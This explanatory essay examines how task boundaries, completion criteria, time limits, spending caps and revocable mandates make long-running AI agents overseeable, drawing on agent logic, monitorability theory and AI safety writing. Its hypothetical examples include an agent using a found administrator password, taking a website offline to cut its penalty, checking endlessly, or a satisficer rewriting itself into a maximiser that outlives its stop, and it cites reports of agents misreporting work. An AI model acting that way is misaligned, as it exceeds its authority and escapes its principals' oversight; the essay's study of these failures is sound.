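# Where a task ends for a long-running AI agent, and why the boundary matters for oversight

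## What a task is and what its boundary has to settle

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop. The model receives an instruction and proposes an action, such as a command to list the files on a server. Software around the model executes the command and feeds the output back, and the model uses it to propose the next action. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user after each answer, an agent keeps going for minutes or, on long assignments, for days. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from conversational answers to persistent work. Evaluation has changed too, and testers who once scored an answer now check for "task closure", meaning that the system has reached the intended final state.

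The harness is the software around the model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of such systems, describe the harness as assembling what the model sees at each turn, calling tools, keeping the memory, controlling execution and handling recovery from errors, while the model makes the decisions. A language model only produces text, so it can delete a file only if other software treats part of that text as a command. Xu and colleagues use "agent" to mean the model and harness together. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, use it for the model and the method that turns its outputs into actions, excluding the harness, partly because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. The wider definition suits questions about what an agent may do and when it stops, since the tool permissions and the timer are usually in the harness.

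The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and delegation is handing the work over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation involves handing over authority and responsibility as well as dividing work into manageable pieces, and that somebody has to answer for the outcome. Economists have long studied the problems that arise when the delegate's motives differ from the principal's. With AI agents, problems can arise even without that difference, because instructions are short. Someone who tells an agent to "fix a piece of code", an example from *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), leaves the agent to interpret the request, choose the actions and decide what to report back.

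Suppose a firm asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server within 48 hours and for at most $500. This task has a result the agent can reach, and limits on time and spending. Now suppose the firm instead tells the agent to "keep the database fast". The agent might run some of the same commands, but this request doesn't specify how fast the database must be or when the agent may stop maintaining it.

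### Tasks, and things that look like tasks

A task is a piece of delegated work with an intended result and a test, called the completion criterion, for whether the agent has reached it. Chen and colleagues define a task in nearly the same terms, as "a specification of a desired end state together with a checkable completion criterion". Their examples are resolving an issue in a software project, booking an itinerary that meets given constraints, and reducing the error rate on an evaluation. The last example fits the definition rather poorly, because until someone sets a target, either any reduction would complete the task or none would.

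The result and the criterion are separate, and a principal can get one right and the other wrong. For the migration, the intended result is a working database on the new server. A criterion might be that both servers hold the same number of records, but that check would pass even if the copying had garbled every accented letter in the customers' names.

Several other units are easy to confuse with a task. Copying one batch of ten thousand records is a step: one action and the result that comes back. Two hundred such steps would move the data, and the migration needs others besides. Chen and colleagues call the number of steps a task requires its horizon. (The "time horizon" common in reports on AI progress is different: it is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate.)

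A run is one continuous execution of the agent. If the new server crashes in the twentieth hour and the harness restarts the agent from its log, the migration has taken two runs but is still one task. One run can also cover two tasks, as when an engineer sees that the agent is about to finish and has it repair an unrelated backup script before it shuts down. A session is a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. The interface sets its limits, so closing a browser window can end the session while the copying continues. Chen and colleagues point out that a session may contain no complete attempt at a task, or one, or many, and that a single attempt may span several sessions if the system saves its state.

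In reinforcement learning, a model is trained by trying tasks repeatedly and earning a reward for success. Each complete attempt is called an episode, and it runs from a fixed starting state to success, failure or a time-out. Evaluations work in much the same way. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, runs each of its test tasks six separate times, with a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. After a time-out in training or testing, the next attempt normally starts from a clean copy of the environment. A firm whose agent times out in hour 48 has no clean copy to go back to unless somebody made one. Its customer records are spread over two servers, and the task still has to be finished.

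The standing role is at the opposite end of the scale from the step. A database administrator's job, for example, generates tasks and outlasts each of them. Xu and colleagues use the term "ongoing responsibility", and argue that its specification must also include the conditions to maintain, an agreed interval, and criteria for closing or renewing the arrangement. They also show that the length of a run is a poor guide to whether the work is a bounded task or an ongoing responsibility. An agent may work through a long chain of dependent steps and be finished when it submits the result. Keeping a service within its operating limits may take only a short run each week, but the responsibility stays open for a quarter.

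The difference also confuses discussion of how capable agents are becoming. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that a system could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do that person's job with no help at all. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because its test tasks include no back-and-forth with a human.

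### One task or many

Even when work has a clear end, it may be unclear how many tasks it contains. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says a task should be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one problem each. METR treats a search for particular facts in ten million words of text the same way. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

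By this test the migration is one task, even though a large part of it can be divided. Several workers could split up the two million records and copy them in parallel. The other steps are harder to divide because each depends on how the others went: converting the records to the new server's format, catching the orders that arrive during the copying, and choosing when the firm's applications switch over.

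A year of monthly sales reports is a harder case. If each report uses only its own month's figures, the reports are twelve short tasks by METR's test. The work takes a year only because December's figures do not exist in January, and waiting does not make a task long in METR's sense. But suppose each report must also correct earlier figures as late invoices come in, and keep its categories comparable with previous months. Whoever writes the September report then needs to know what the June writer decided, and why. The more the reports depend on each other in this way, the closer they are to being one task.

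The definition in *The Horizon Gap* requires a checkable end state, which does not determine whether twelve monthly reports are one task or twelve. "The March report is on the director's desk" is a checkable end state, and so is "all twelve reports are on the director's desk by 10 January". "All thousand problems have correct solutions" is one too, so both a bundle and its pieces can qualify as tasks. But if the director says "send me a report every month" and names no last month, the arrangement as a whole is not a task because it has no end state to check. The agent instead has a standing role that produces one task a month.

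METR designed its test to measure difficulty, which is why the test depends on whether the pieces are independent. A principal has other reasons to care how many tasks there are. If the year of reports is one task, the agent might reasonably keep its access to the firm's accounts from January to December, but if it is twelve tasks, the access could lapse at eleven points, and somebody could decide each time whether to renew it. The work itself doesn't dictate that choice, and a firm can sensibly treat even a tightly connected year of reports as twelve delegations because it wants to decide twelve times whether the agent should have access.

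### What a boundary has to settle

Xu and colleagues define a task to include its objective, constraints, available resources, permissions and conditions for valid completion. It is more useful to separate the result and the criterion for judging it from the rest, because we can then say that an agent finished a migration but overspent. The task boundary separates the task from everything else, and drawing it means settling four things.

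A task's boundary has to settle, among other things, which actions the agent may take. A request to move a database clearly covers reading the old copy and writing to the new server. It doesn't specify whether the agent may take the firm's website offline for an hour, or delete the old copy once the new one works. Leaving deletion unspecified is the more dangerous of the two. Tomašev and colleagues list deleting a database among the irreversible actions that call for stricter limits on authority than actions such as drafting an email.

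The boundary also has to settle duration and resources. The request sets limits of 48 hours and $500, but the firm has not said whether the $500 covers the fees for running the model or only the server rent, or whether the clock stops while the agent waits six hours for an engineer to approve something.

The task needs a completion criterion, which must still work while the business is running. The old database keeps taking orders during the move, so "two million records" is only how many there were when somebody counted.

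Principals most easily forget to settle what happens to work that is unfinished or that the agent has passed on. Suppose the agent has copied 1.6 million records by hour 48. It could undo everything, leave the two halves as they are, or hand the job to an engineer along with a log. It may also have started sub-agents to do parts of its task, and they may still be copying. A temporary machine it rented on the first day keeps costing money until somebody switches it off.

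OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, required an assistant to act within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope defined which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (money, time, access to data) and when it must pause to ask. The document suggested recording the scope in a form with fields for the allowed tools, constraints on those tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and additional free-text details. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything the assistant reads back a budget of $4,000, the use of a saved travel account and a 24-hour deadline.

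The form handles permitted actions, time and money well. It covers the fourth part of a boundary with rules instead of a field. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope, and all sub-agents must work under the same scope and obey requests to stop. For actions that the assistant cannot undo, the text recommends backups and written instructions for reversal, in case the system shuts down halfway. The form has no field for completion, so the test of whether the work is done would have to go into the free text or stay implicit, as it does in the London trip, where everyone knows what it means to book a hotel room.

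OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values, as it announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found two changes that affect task boundaries. The rule on controlling side effects was at the root level, which no user can override, and is now a default that users can explicitly set aside. This leaves more of the boundary to the principal. A new note also bars the model from getting round a restriction by doing the forbidden action indirectly or by delegating it, for example to a sub-agent.

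### How the parts come apart

Settling one part of a boundary does not settle the others. Suppose by hour 30 every record is on the new server, every check passes and the bill is $310, but the agent used an administrator's password it found in a configuration file. The agent completed the task but went outside its bounds to do it. Mittal and colleagues cite work by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", which found that users often regretted delegating when an agent went beyond what they had authorised, although they rated the output a success.

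"Keep the database fast" can go wrong in the opposite way. An agent might use only the tools on its list, spend three dollars a day, and keep rebuilding indexes and rewriting slow queries for as long as the firm leaves it running. It would never finish, even though it broke no rules. A daily spending limit wouldn't prevent this, because it resets every morning. The migration can also fail when the agent respects every limit, if it stops on time but leaves 400,000 records unmigrated.

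These are different faults with different remedies, and someone overseeing an agent may not notice any of them unaided. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about using AI agents, from January 2025 to June 2026, and found 4,367 that described an agent mishandling its work. The complaints included agents that overstepped their authority, misreported what they had done, or used up time and money without making progress. People post about what annoys them, so these numbers cannot show how common such failures are, and the researchers do not use them that way. They also presented failure scenarios to 73 experienced users, who judged the more severe failures harder to notice. The group was small, and the researchers did not measure whether these users would actually have missed the failures. Still, an overseer who expects to miss the worst failures while watching an agent has a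 reason to put limits in writing, because a $900 bill is easy to compare with a $500 cap.

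## Goals that can be finished and goals that cannot

Moving a database differs from keeping it fast in a way that the philosopher Zeno Vendler described in 1957, when he sorted English verbs by how the things they describe take up time. In his scheme, drawing a circle is an accomplishment, which has a built-in end, and running is an activity, which can stop at any point. The linguistic study *English and Russian event annotation* tells them apart by imagining an interruption. Someone who stops running halfway round the park has still run, but someone who stops halfway round a circle has not drawn one.

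Vendler's other two classes are states and achievements. States, such as knowing or loving, hold for a while. Achievements, such as reaching a summit or finding a lost key, happen at an instant, though hours of work may come before them. This makes requests that begin with "find" awkward to delegate, because the search itself is an activity that an agent could continue for as long as somebody pays.

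Whether a phrase describes an activity or an accomplishment depends on the whole phrase, not just the verb. "She ran" describes an activity, while "she ran a mile" describes an accomplishment. Principals can therefore give a task an end by rewording the request. "Tune the database" has no built-in end, but "get the ten slowest queries under a second each" does. A time limit, as in "she ran for an hour", ends the activity without defining a result. An agent told to tune the database for an hour will stop on time, but nobody can judge from the request whether it succeeded.

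### Achievement and maintenance goals

Computer scientists drew a similar line when they began programming software agents with explicit goals, long before agents ran on language models. An agent meets an achievement goal by bringing about a certain state. A maintenance goal is a goal of keeping a state true over time. (Despite the name, an achievement goal usually calls for one of Vendler's accomplishments, as the migration does.)

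*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) expresses both kinds of goal in temporal logic, a notation for statements whose truth can change over time. Let p be a statement such as "all records are on the new server". Then ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time, and □p means that p is true now and at all later times. An achievement goal for p is ◇p, and a maintenance goal is □p. Each symbol can be defined using the other. For example, □p is equivalent to ¬◇¬p, which means that p is never false from now on.

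In one variant they describe, the agent keeps p true until something else happens, which would suit an old server that must stay up until the new one takes over. In another, a "reactive" maintenance goal, □(¬p → ◇p), the agent waits for p to fail and then restores it.

An agent never completes a maintenance goal the way it completes a migration, so it is unclear what progress on a maintenance goal would mean. Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015), in *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, describe a Mars rover that must keep its battery at 30% or more while it explores a rock and a canyon. Whenever the charge drops too low, the rover gets an achievement goal, recharging, which it can finish. The maintenance goal ends only when it stops being relevant, which happens once the rover has explored both places. After exploring the rock, the rover estimates that the maintenance goal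 is 50% complete. It then finds four targets in the canyon, so it has done one item out of five and the estimate drops to 20%. A principal watching a progress bar couldn't tell that the rover had lost no progress and had only learned more about the work that remained.

### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out the conditions under which an agent, human or artificial, can give up a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. The agent believes that p is false and wants it to become true, and it keeps wanting this until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a compact version, here with x for the agent and slightly simplified notation:

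BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ [GOAL(x, ◇p) UNTIL (BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p))]

They call such an agent "fanatically" committed. Neither expense nor a change of mind by whoever originally wanted p is a reason for it to stop. The two permitted reasons are beliefs, which can be wrong, so an agent that mistakenly believes it has copied every record may drop the migration and still satisfy the definition. The definition also doesn't cover maintaining a condition that already holds, because the agent has to start out believing that p is false.

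An agent may never come to believe that its goal has been achieved or that it is impossible. Cohen and Levesque dealt with this by assuming that no agent keeps a persistent goal forever, and Munindar Singh attacked the assumption. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) quotes his example of an agent with a persistent goal that the German politician Helmut Kohl be on top of Mount Everest. Suppose the agent never believes that this is impossible and never falsely believes that Kohl is there. The assumption requires the agent to drop the goal eventually, but it may do so only if it believes that Kohl is on top or that he never will be. Since it never believes the latter, it must at some point believe that Kohl is there, and it must be right. The assumption therefore implies that Kohl will reach the top even if neither he nor the agent tries to get him there.

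Creel repairs the theory by replacing the general assumption with narrower ones. In delegated work, a principal who does not want an agent to persist forever needs something to stop it, such as a timer, and can't just assume that it will stop.

In the relativised version of the persistent goal, the agent holds the goal relative to some reason q. This adds a third case in which it may drop the goal, when it comes to believe that q is false. Suppose the firm wants its database moved because the lease on the old server runs out in December. If the agent learns that the lease has been extended, it may stop, even though the migration is neither finished nor impossible. Levesque and colleagues mention in a footnote that this condition could also cover an expiry date. But the formula only sets how long the agent has to keep the goal. Once the agent believes that q is false, it may stop or carry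 on, so a principal who needs it to stop has to require that separately.

One result about teams in *On Acting Together* also applies to delegation. Two drivers agree that one will lead the other until the follower knows the way home. If the follower recognises a street and turns off without signalling, the leader does not know what happened. In the theory, a team member who privately concludes that the shared goal has been achieved or is impossible acquires the goal of making this known to the others. Levesque and colleagues think this explains why contracts normally have concrete deliverables. By the same reasoning, an agent that finishes the migration on Saturday and tells nobody has achieved the intended result but still has to tell the firm.

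### What a log can show

Suppose an overseer has an accurate log of everything that has happened so far. If the goal is ◇p, a single entry showing that p is true confirms that the agent has met it. Without such an entry, the overseer can't conclude that the goal will never be met, because p may come true tomorrow. If the goal is □p, a single failure shows that the agent has not met it, but even a year without failures doesn't confirm that it has, because the database could slow down in the next minute.

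"Every request is eventually answered" is harder to check than either. In symbols it is □(r → ◇a), where r is the arrival of a request and a is its answer. The overseer cannot refute the claim, because a request that has waited for a month may still get an answer. The overseer also cannot confirm it, even if every request so far has been answered, because the next one may wait forever.

| Goal | Can a finite log confirm it? | Can a finite log refute it? | A version that a log can settle either way |
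|---|---|---|---|
| ◇p: p at some time | Yes, once p is true | No | p by Friday |
| □p: p at all times | No | Yes, at the first failure | p at all times until 31 December |
| □(r → ◇a): every request is eventually answered | No | No | Every request received by 30 December gets an answer within 24 hours |

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) supplied the general theory. It treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that halts repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of such sequences. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair it. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, and every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. So □p is a safety property, while ◇p and the rule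 about requests are liveness properties. Termination is also a liveness property, so if the only rule is that an agent must stop eventually, nobody can ever catch it breaking the rule, however long it has been running.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose a property P requires that the agent never delete a record before copying it and that all the records eventually reach the new server. The safety part of P allows every execution that never makes P unattainable, so an early deletion would violate it. The liveness part excludes only those executions in which P always remains attainable but is never met, as when the agent postpones the copying forever. The log will show an early deletion, but it can't show that a postponement is permanent.

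The word "until" can imply both parts. On Alpern and Schneider's reading, "keep the old server running until the new one takes over" forbids switching the old server off early and also requires the new one to take over eventually. The UNTIL in the definition of a persistent goal lacks the second requirement, so the goal can last forever. A principal who writes "until" in an instruction may not have decided which meaning they intend.

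Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, turns the analysis into a test of whether monitoring is worth starting. A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle whether it holds. By this test ◇p and □p are monitorable and the rule about requests is not. The reactive maintenance goal also fails, because □(¬p → ◇p) has the same form as the rule about requests, with the failure of p as the request and its return as the answer. An agent could leave the database slow for a month without violating that goal, provided it eventually fixed the problem, which is presumably not what anyone setting such a goal intends.

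Time limits solve the problem, although the rule about requests needs two. The 24-hour limit makes the rule refutable, because the overseer can call it a failure once a request has gone a day without an answer. The closing date makes the rule confirmable, because no later requests count. A time limit also changes what the principal is asking for, since an agent asked for a result by Friday has failed if it delivers on Saturday.

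These results assume that any continuation is possible, but a real overseer can usually rule some out. If the agent has wiped the only copy of the records, the overseer can conclude immediately that they will never reach the new server. That conclusion depends on knowledge of disks and backups as well as on the log. Cohen and Levesque's agent needs the same kind of knowledge before it can believe that p will never be true, and for many goals nobody has it.

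### Episodes, continuing tasks and options

Some reinforcement learning tasks are divided into episodes, while others, called continuing tasks, have no final state. Behaviour is usually measured by total reward, but on a continuing task, rewards of 1 per step and 2 per step both add up to infinity, so their totals can't show that 2 is better. The common remedy is to discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ just below 1. A reward of 1 per step then adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. Discounting makes the total finite, but it doesn't give the model a point at which to stop.

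In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the option, a unit of behaviour with its own end. An option consists of a set of states in which it can begin, a policy for choosing actions, and a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches a given state. An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, and ends once the door is open. An agent that keeps a database fast might have an option for rebuilding an index. The option ends when the index is rebuilt, but the agent still has the goal of keeping the database fast.

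The termination condition has to cover failure as well. If the option for rebuilding an index ends only when the index is complete, a full disk can keep it running indefinitely. In the simplest kind of option, termination depends only on the current state, so a time-out is impossible unless the state includes a clock. Sutton and his co-authors therefore allowed termination to depend on what has happened since the option began. They also showed that an agent can gain by interrupting an option when switching to another has a higher expected value. This resembles dropping a relativised goal, because the agent stops when the reason for continuing has gone, even though the work is neither finished nor impossible.

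### Four requests that resist an end

"Keep the database fast" is a maintenance goal, and it becomes checkable once somebody defines "fast". If "fast" means that every query takes less than 200 milliseconds, the agent will probably fail within hours. A more sensible definition allows brief slowdowns but requires the agent to restore query speed within ten minutes each time, for the next quarter. An overseer can tell that the agent has failed as soon as a slowdown lasts more than ten minutes, and that it has succeeded if the quarter ends without one. The original request didn't include the ten-minute limit or the quarter, so the principal has to supply both.

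"Find a cure" for some disease looks like an achievement goal, and it is complete if trials establish a cure. It is much harder to establish that the goal is impossible, because ten thousand failed compounds don't show that the next one will fail, and there is seldom a medical proof that no cure exists. An agent with a persistent goal would therefore keep searching for as long as it could. Such searches normally end because of a relativised condition, such as the money going elsewhere or a vaccine making the disease so rare that a cure matters less.

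"Improve sales" has at least three readings. If any increase counts, the agent is finished when the shop sells one more kettle than last month. If the firm wants higher sales that stay high, it has given the agent an achievement goal followed by a maintenance goal. But it may well mean that more is always better, which makes the goal open-ended, and then neither ◇ nor □ captures it. Both symbols divide possible histories into those that satisfy the goal and those that don't. An open-ended goal ranks histories instead, and if there is always a better one, no history counts as finished. (An agent can also treat a perfectly finishable goal this way, by maximising its certainty of success.)

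An agent can finish research on an open question if the principal asks for an answer and not for a particular one. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe a query goal, ◇(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(¬p)), which the agent meets by coming to believe either that p is true or that it is false. A counterexample completes the request "find out whether this conjecture is true" and shows that the request "prove this conjecture" is impossible, so the agent can stop in either case. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, both requests stay open. A weakness of the query goal is that it requires only belief, so an agent that convinces itself with a bad proof has met it.

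### Ways to supply an end

The simplest way to end such work is to set a fixed term. For example, the agent searches for a cure until 31 December and then hands over its notes. As with Vendler's "ran for an hour", the work ends at a set time whatever the result. The term may also expire a week before the decisive experiment. And if the instructions reward only what happens within the term, maintenance in December whose benefits come in January will seem like wasted effort.

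Renewal softens the cut-off by letting the principal start another term, but it works only if somebody makes a real decision each time. A manager who has approved eleven monthly renewals may approve the twelfth without reading the report, and the arrangement is then endless in practice. If nobody remembers to make the decision, the work is interrupted when the default is to lapse, but the agent keeps running when the default is to continue.

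A milestone replaces the endless goal with one the agent can achieve, such as finding three compounds that kill the pathogen in a dish. Reaching it may not give the principal what they wanted, because many compounds that work in a dish fail in patients. The milestone may also take more work than anyone expected, as in the Mars rover example. A milestone still has the form ◇p, so without a deadline, an agent that never reaches it never stops.

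With a spending cap, the principal knows the largest possible loss in advance, which is a considerable advantage when nobody can estimate the chance of success. But the cap doesn't depend on progress, so it stops a search that is about to succeed at the same dollar amount as one that was hopeless from the start. It also can't end work that has stopped costing money. An agent that spends nothing while it waits for a supplier's reply could wait forever without reaching the cap.

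Each device fails in a different way, so it makes sense to combine them. The search for a cure might run until the agent has three promising compounds, until 31 December or until it has spent $200,000, whichever comes first. In the relativised form, q would be the condition that the date has not passed and the money has not run out. Whether a current agent obeys such stop signals is a separate, empirical question.

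### Standing mandates

Some designers want agents whose authority does not end when a task does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a framework for always-present personal assistants that act under a "standing, revocable mandate". The mandate defines what the agent may do on the principal's behalf and remains in force until the principal withdraws it.

When no request starts the work, the agent has to judge for itself when to act, which Ferreira calls the activation problem. In the paper's example, an assistant notices three things within a short time: a critical warning from a system at the user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user has not moved for hours. The warning should come first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and a summary of the messages can come later. If the messages had said that one of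 the children was on the way to hospital, they would have come first. A maintenance goal such as "keep me informed" doesn't settle this order.

Ferreira proposes analysing such agents in behavioural episodes, each covering the time in which the agent notices something, weighs it, and then acts, asks, waits or deliberately does nothing. Episodes divide an open-ended arrangement into finite pieces, much as options do, and an overseer could review them one by one. Ferreira also calls for a traceable record of restraint. This would be useful because a log of only tool calls would look the same whether the assistant had decided to keep quiet about the health alert or had never noticed it.

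The framework separates revoking the mandate from shutting the agent down. Revocation ends the agent's authority to act for the principal, while a shutdown ends its operation. Different parties may hold the two powers, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer. If the customer revokes the mandate, the agent may keep running with no one to act for. If the vendor shuts the agent down instead, the mandate may still be in force, and somebody has to decide whether it applies when the agent restarts.

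In Cohen and Levesque's terms, a revocable mandate resembles a relativised commitment in which q is "the principal has not revoked this". It ends only if the principal acts, which is a weakness because people forget that they have given an assistant access to their messages, and a principal who has died cannot revoke anything. Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence on how often principals would withdraw mandates they no longer want. The agreed interval in Xu and colleagues' "ongoing responsibility" guards against mandates continuing through neglect. A principal could combine the two in a mandate that is revocable on any day and lapses every quarter unless somebody renews it. A principal who forgot to renew it would then be without an assistant for a few days, which is easier to put right than a year of unsupervised access.

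## Why a limited goal can still call for unlimited effort

Moving the database has a clear end, which is when every record is on the new server. But the agent can never be completely certain that every record is there, and one more check would make it slightly more certain. The goal doesn't determine whether the agent should check three times or three million times.

### Orders with an end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI safety researchers, has suggested that the first very capable AI systems might be safer if they only carried out limited orders. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes a system that follows a series of orders from people, can accomplish each with a bounded amount of effort and resources, and has no open-ended goals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

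In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasts "genies" with "sovereigns". According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign autonomously pursues objectives that may be very long-range. Yudkowsky's task-directed system is a genie. Bostrom thinks the line between the two is thin, and the summary adds that an AI with an ordinary office job would also count as a sovereign. By that standard, Ferreira's personal assistant with its standing mandate is a small sovereign. The types differ in who chooses the next objective, which does not determine how much the system can do to pursue it.

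Arbital lists several advantages of limited orders. The system can ask its user about an ambiguous order before or during the work. It needs only enough power for the task at hand. And describing a safe way to cure cancer, though hard, may be easier than describing everything people value. Yudkowsky's hopes are modest even so: the page puts the improvement at a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". (Paul Christiano objects that such a system would need too much human input, which is a question about oversight.)

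Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, is much more optimistic. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, such as translating a text or designing a part, whose tasks are naturally bounded in scope and duration because customers want results without undue cost or delay. He considers even building a new service a bounded task. He also argues that stronger optimisation can make such systems safer, just as optimising a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers.

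### The cauldron

Yudkowsky and Drexler both rely on tasks that take limited effort to accomplish. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows how a task can look limited and still lack this property. His example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water.

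Suppose Mickey does this by writing a program that scores an outcome 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The program predicts the expected score for each action the broom could take, then selects an action with a high expected score. Because the only possible scores are 1 and 0, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full.

At first the broom fetches water, as intended. Eventually the program calculates a 99.9% probability that the cauldron is full, so stopping has an expected score of 0.999. But the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If another bucket would raise the probability to 99.95%, fetching it has an expected score of 0.9995. The gain is tiny, but stopping gains nothing, so the broom fetches the bucket. The program makes the same choice again at 99.95%, because its score doesn't account for the water on the floor and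 another bucket still raises the probability slightly.

Soares stresses that the score is bounded. Mickey did not offer a point per bucket, which would obviously reward overfilling. The problem arises because the agent maximises its expected score, and the probability of success can keep rising towards 1 without ever reaching it. In Bostrom's version, an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips keeps counting them indefinitely because it can't rule out that its memory is faulty.

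A limited overall goal may not be enough either. Soares points out that a system with such a goal can contain subprocesses that maximise something else, such as memory efficiency. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* therefore describes "taskishness" as a system trying to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation.

### When another check stops being worthwhile

The broom has spare resources, and its score charges nothing for using them. Putting a price on effort changes the result. Suppose the agent has copied the database, and an undetected fault in the copy would cost the firm 1,000. A check costs 10 and finds any fault there is, and repairs are free. If p is the probability of a fault, the expected benefit of a check is 1,000p, so checking is worthwhile when

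1,000p > 10, or p > 0.01.

An agent that is 95% sure of the copy should check it, because it spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 50. Once it is 99% sure, another check gains nothing and it can stop. If checks used no resources, any chance of a bad copy would justify one, and an agent that can't fully trust its own checks never gets that chance down to zero.

A check that really found every fault would settle the matter in one go. Real checks miss things, as when a count of records fails to reveal garbled names. So suppose each check has only a 50% chance of finding a fault, independently of earlier checks. Its expected benefit is then 500p, and the agent should stop once p is 2% or less. If the agent starts out 90% sure and no check finds anything, the calculation goes like this:

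| Check | Probability of a fault beforehand | Expected benefit | Cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Second | 5.3% | 26 | 10 | Yes |
| Third | 2.7% | 14 | 10 | Yes |
| Fourth | 1.4% | 7 | 10 | No |

The agent is still a maximiser even though it stops after three checks. *In praise of maximizing with some caveats*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that rational maximisers in general take account of the value of information and of what else they could do with their time. If checks took no time or other resources, the same agent would keep checking after twenty clean results, although the probability of a fault would by then be below one in nine million.

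The number of checks also depends less on the stakes than one might expect. If the penalty for a fault were a million instead of a thousand, the agent would run thirteen checks instead of three, because each clean check roughly halves the remaining doubt. This assumes the checks are independent. Running one script thirteen times may reveal no more than running it once, and an agent that keeps finding reasons to distrust its checks could keep checking for much longer. Still, even a modest penalty for effort does much to prevent endless checking.

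But the price has to include everything that matters. Suppose each check also slows down the firm's website and loses it 60 in orders, and nobody told the agent. The true cost of a check is then 70, so a check is worthwhile only if p is above 14%. At 10%, the firm would prefer no checks. The agent runs three and counts their cost as 30, but they cost the firm 210.

The problem gets worse if the agent can choose how to check. Suppose a check carries a penalty of 10 while the website is up but only 9 while it is down, because the server is less busy. The agent will take the site offline every time to reduce the penalty by 1. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about.

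Drexler's argument that optimisation reduces risk has the same structure but makes a more favourable assumption. He requires the objective to be bounded in space, time and scope, and to penalise both resource use and unintended effects that matter to people. With those penalties, a better optimiser does less damage. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether designers can specify them. Drexler suggests that AI models trained to predict human approval could flag the effects a designer forgot. That seems plausible for a website going offline, which most people would recognise as harmful, but less so for harms that nobody has yet noticed or discussed.

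### Settling for good enough

If penalties are hard to set correctly, a designer might instead build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough rather than looking for the best. "Stop once you are 99% sure" is a satisficing rule.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that needs an expected nine paperclips. A 90% chance of ten is enough, so the agent doesn't go on to count its paperclips obsessively. Armstrong objects that the rule doesn't restrict how the agent reaches its target, so it could turn itself into a maximiser or build one. For an agent that can modify itself, this may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

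A reader of the essay supplied an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. The agent's target is an expected nine paperclips, and it enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expected result before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its target. If it rewrites itself as a maximiser before the toss, it will refuse the nine and get ten when it wins, which raises its expected result to (8 + 10)/2 = 9 and meets the target.

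The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for most cases, because a satisficer that already has a good enough plan has no reason to change itself. But the argument does show that becoming or building a maximiser passes the satisficer's test, so the test doesn't prevent either. A maximiser that the agent built might also keep working after the agent had met its target and stopped, like the child process that Soares imagines a suspended agent leaving behind.

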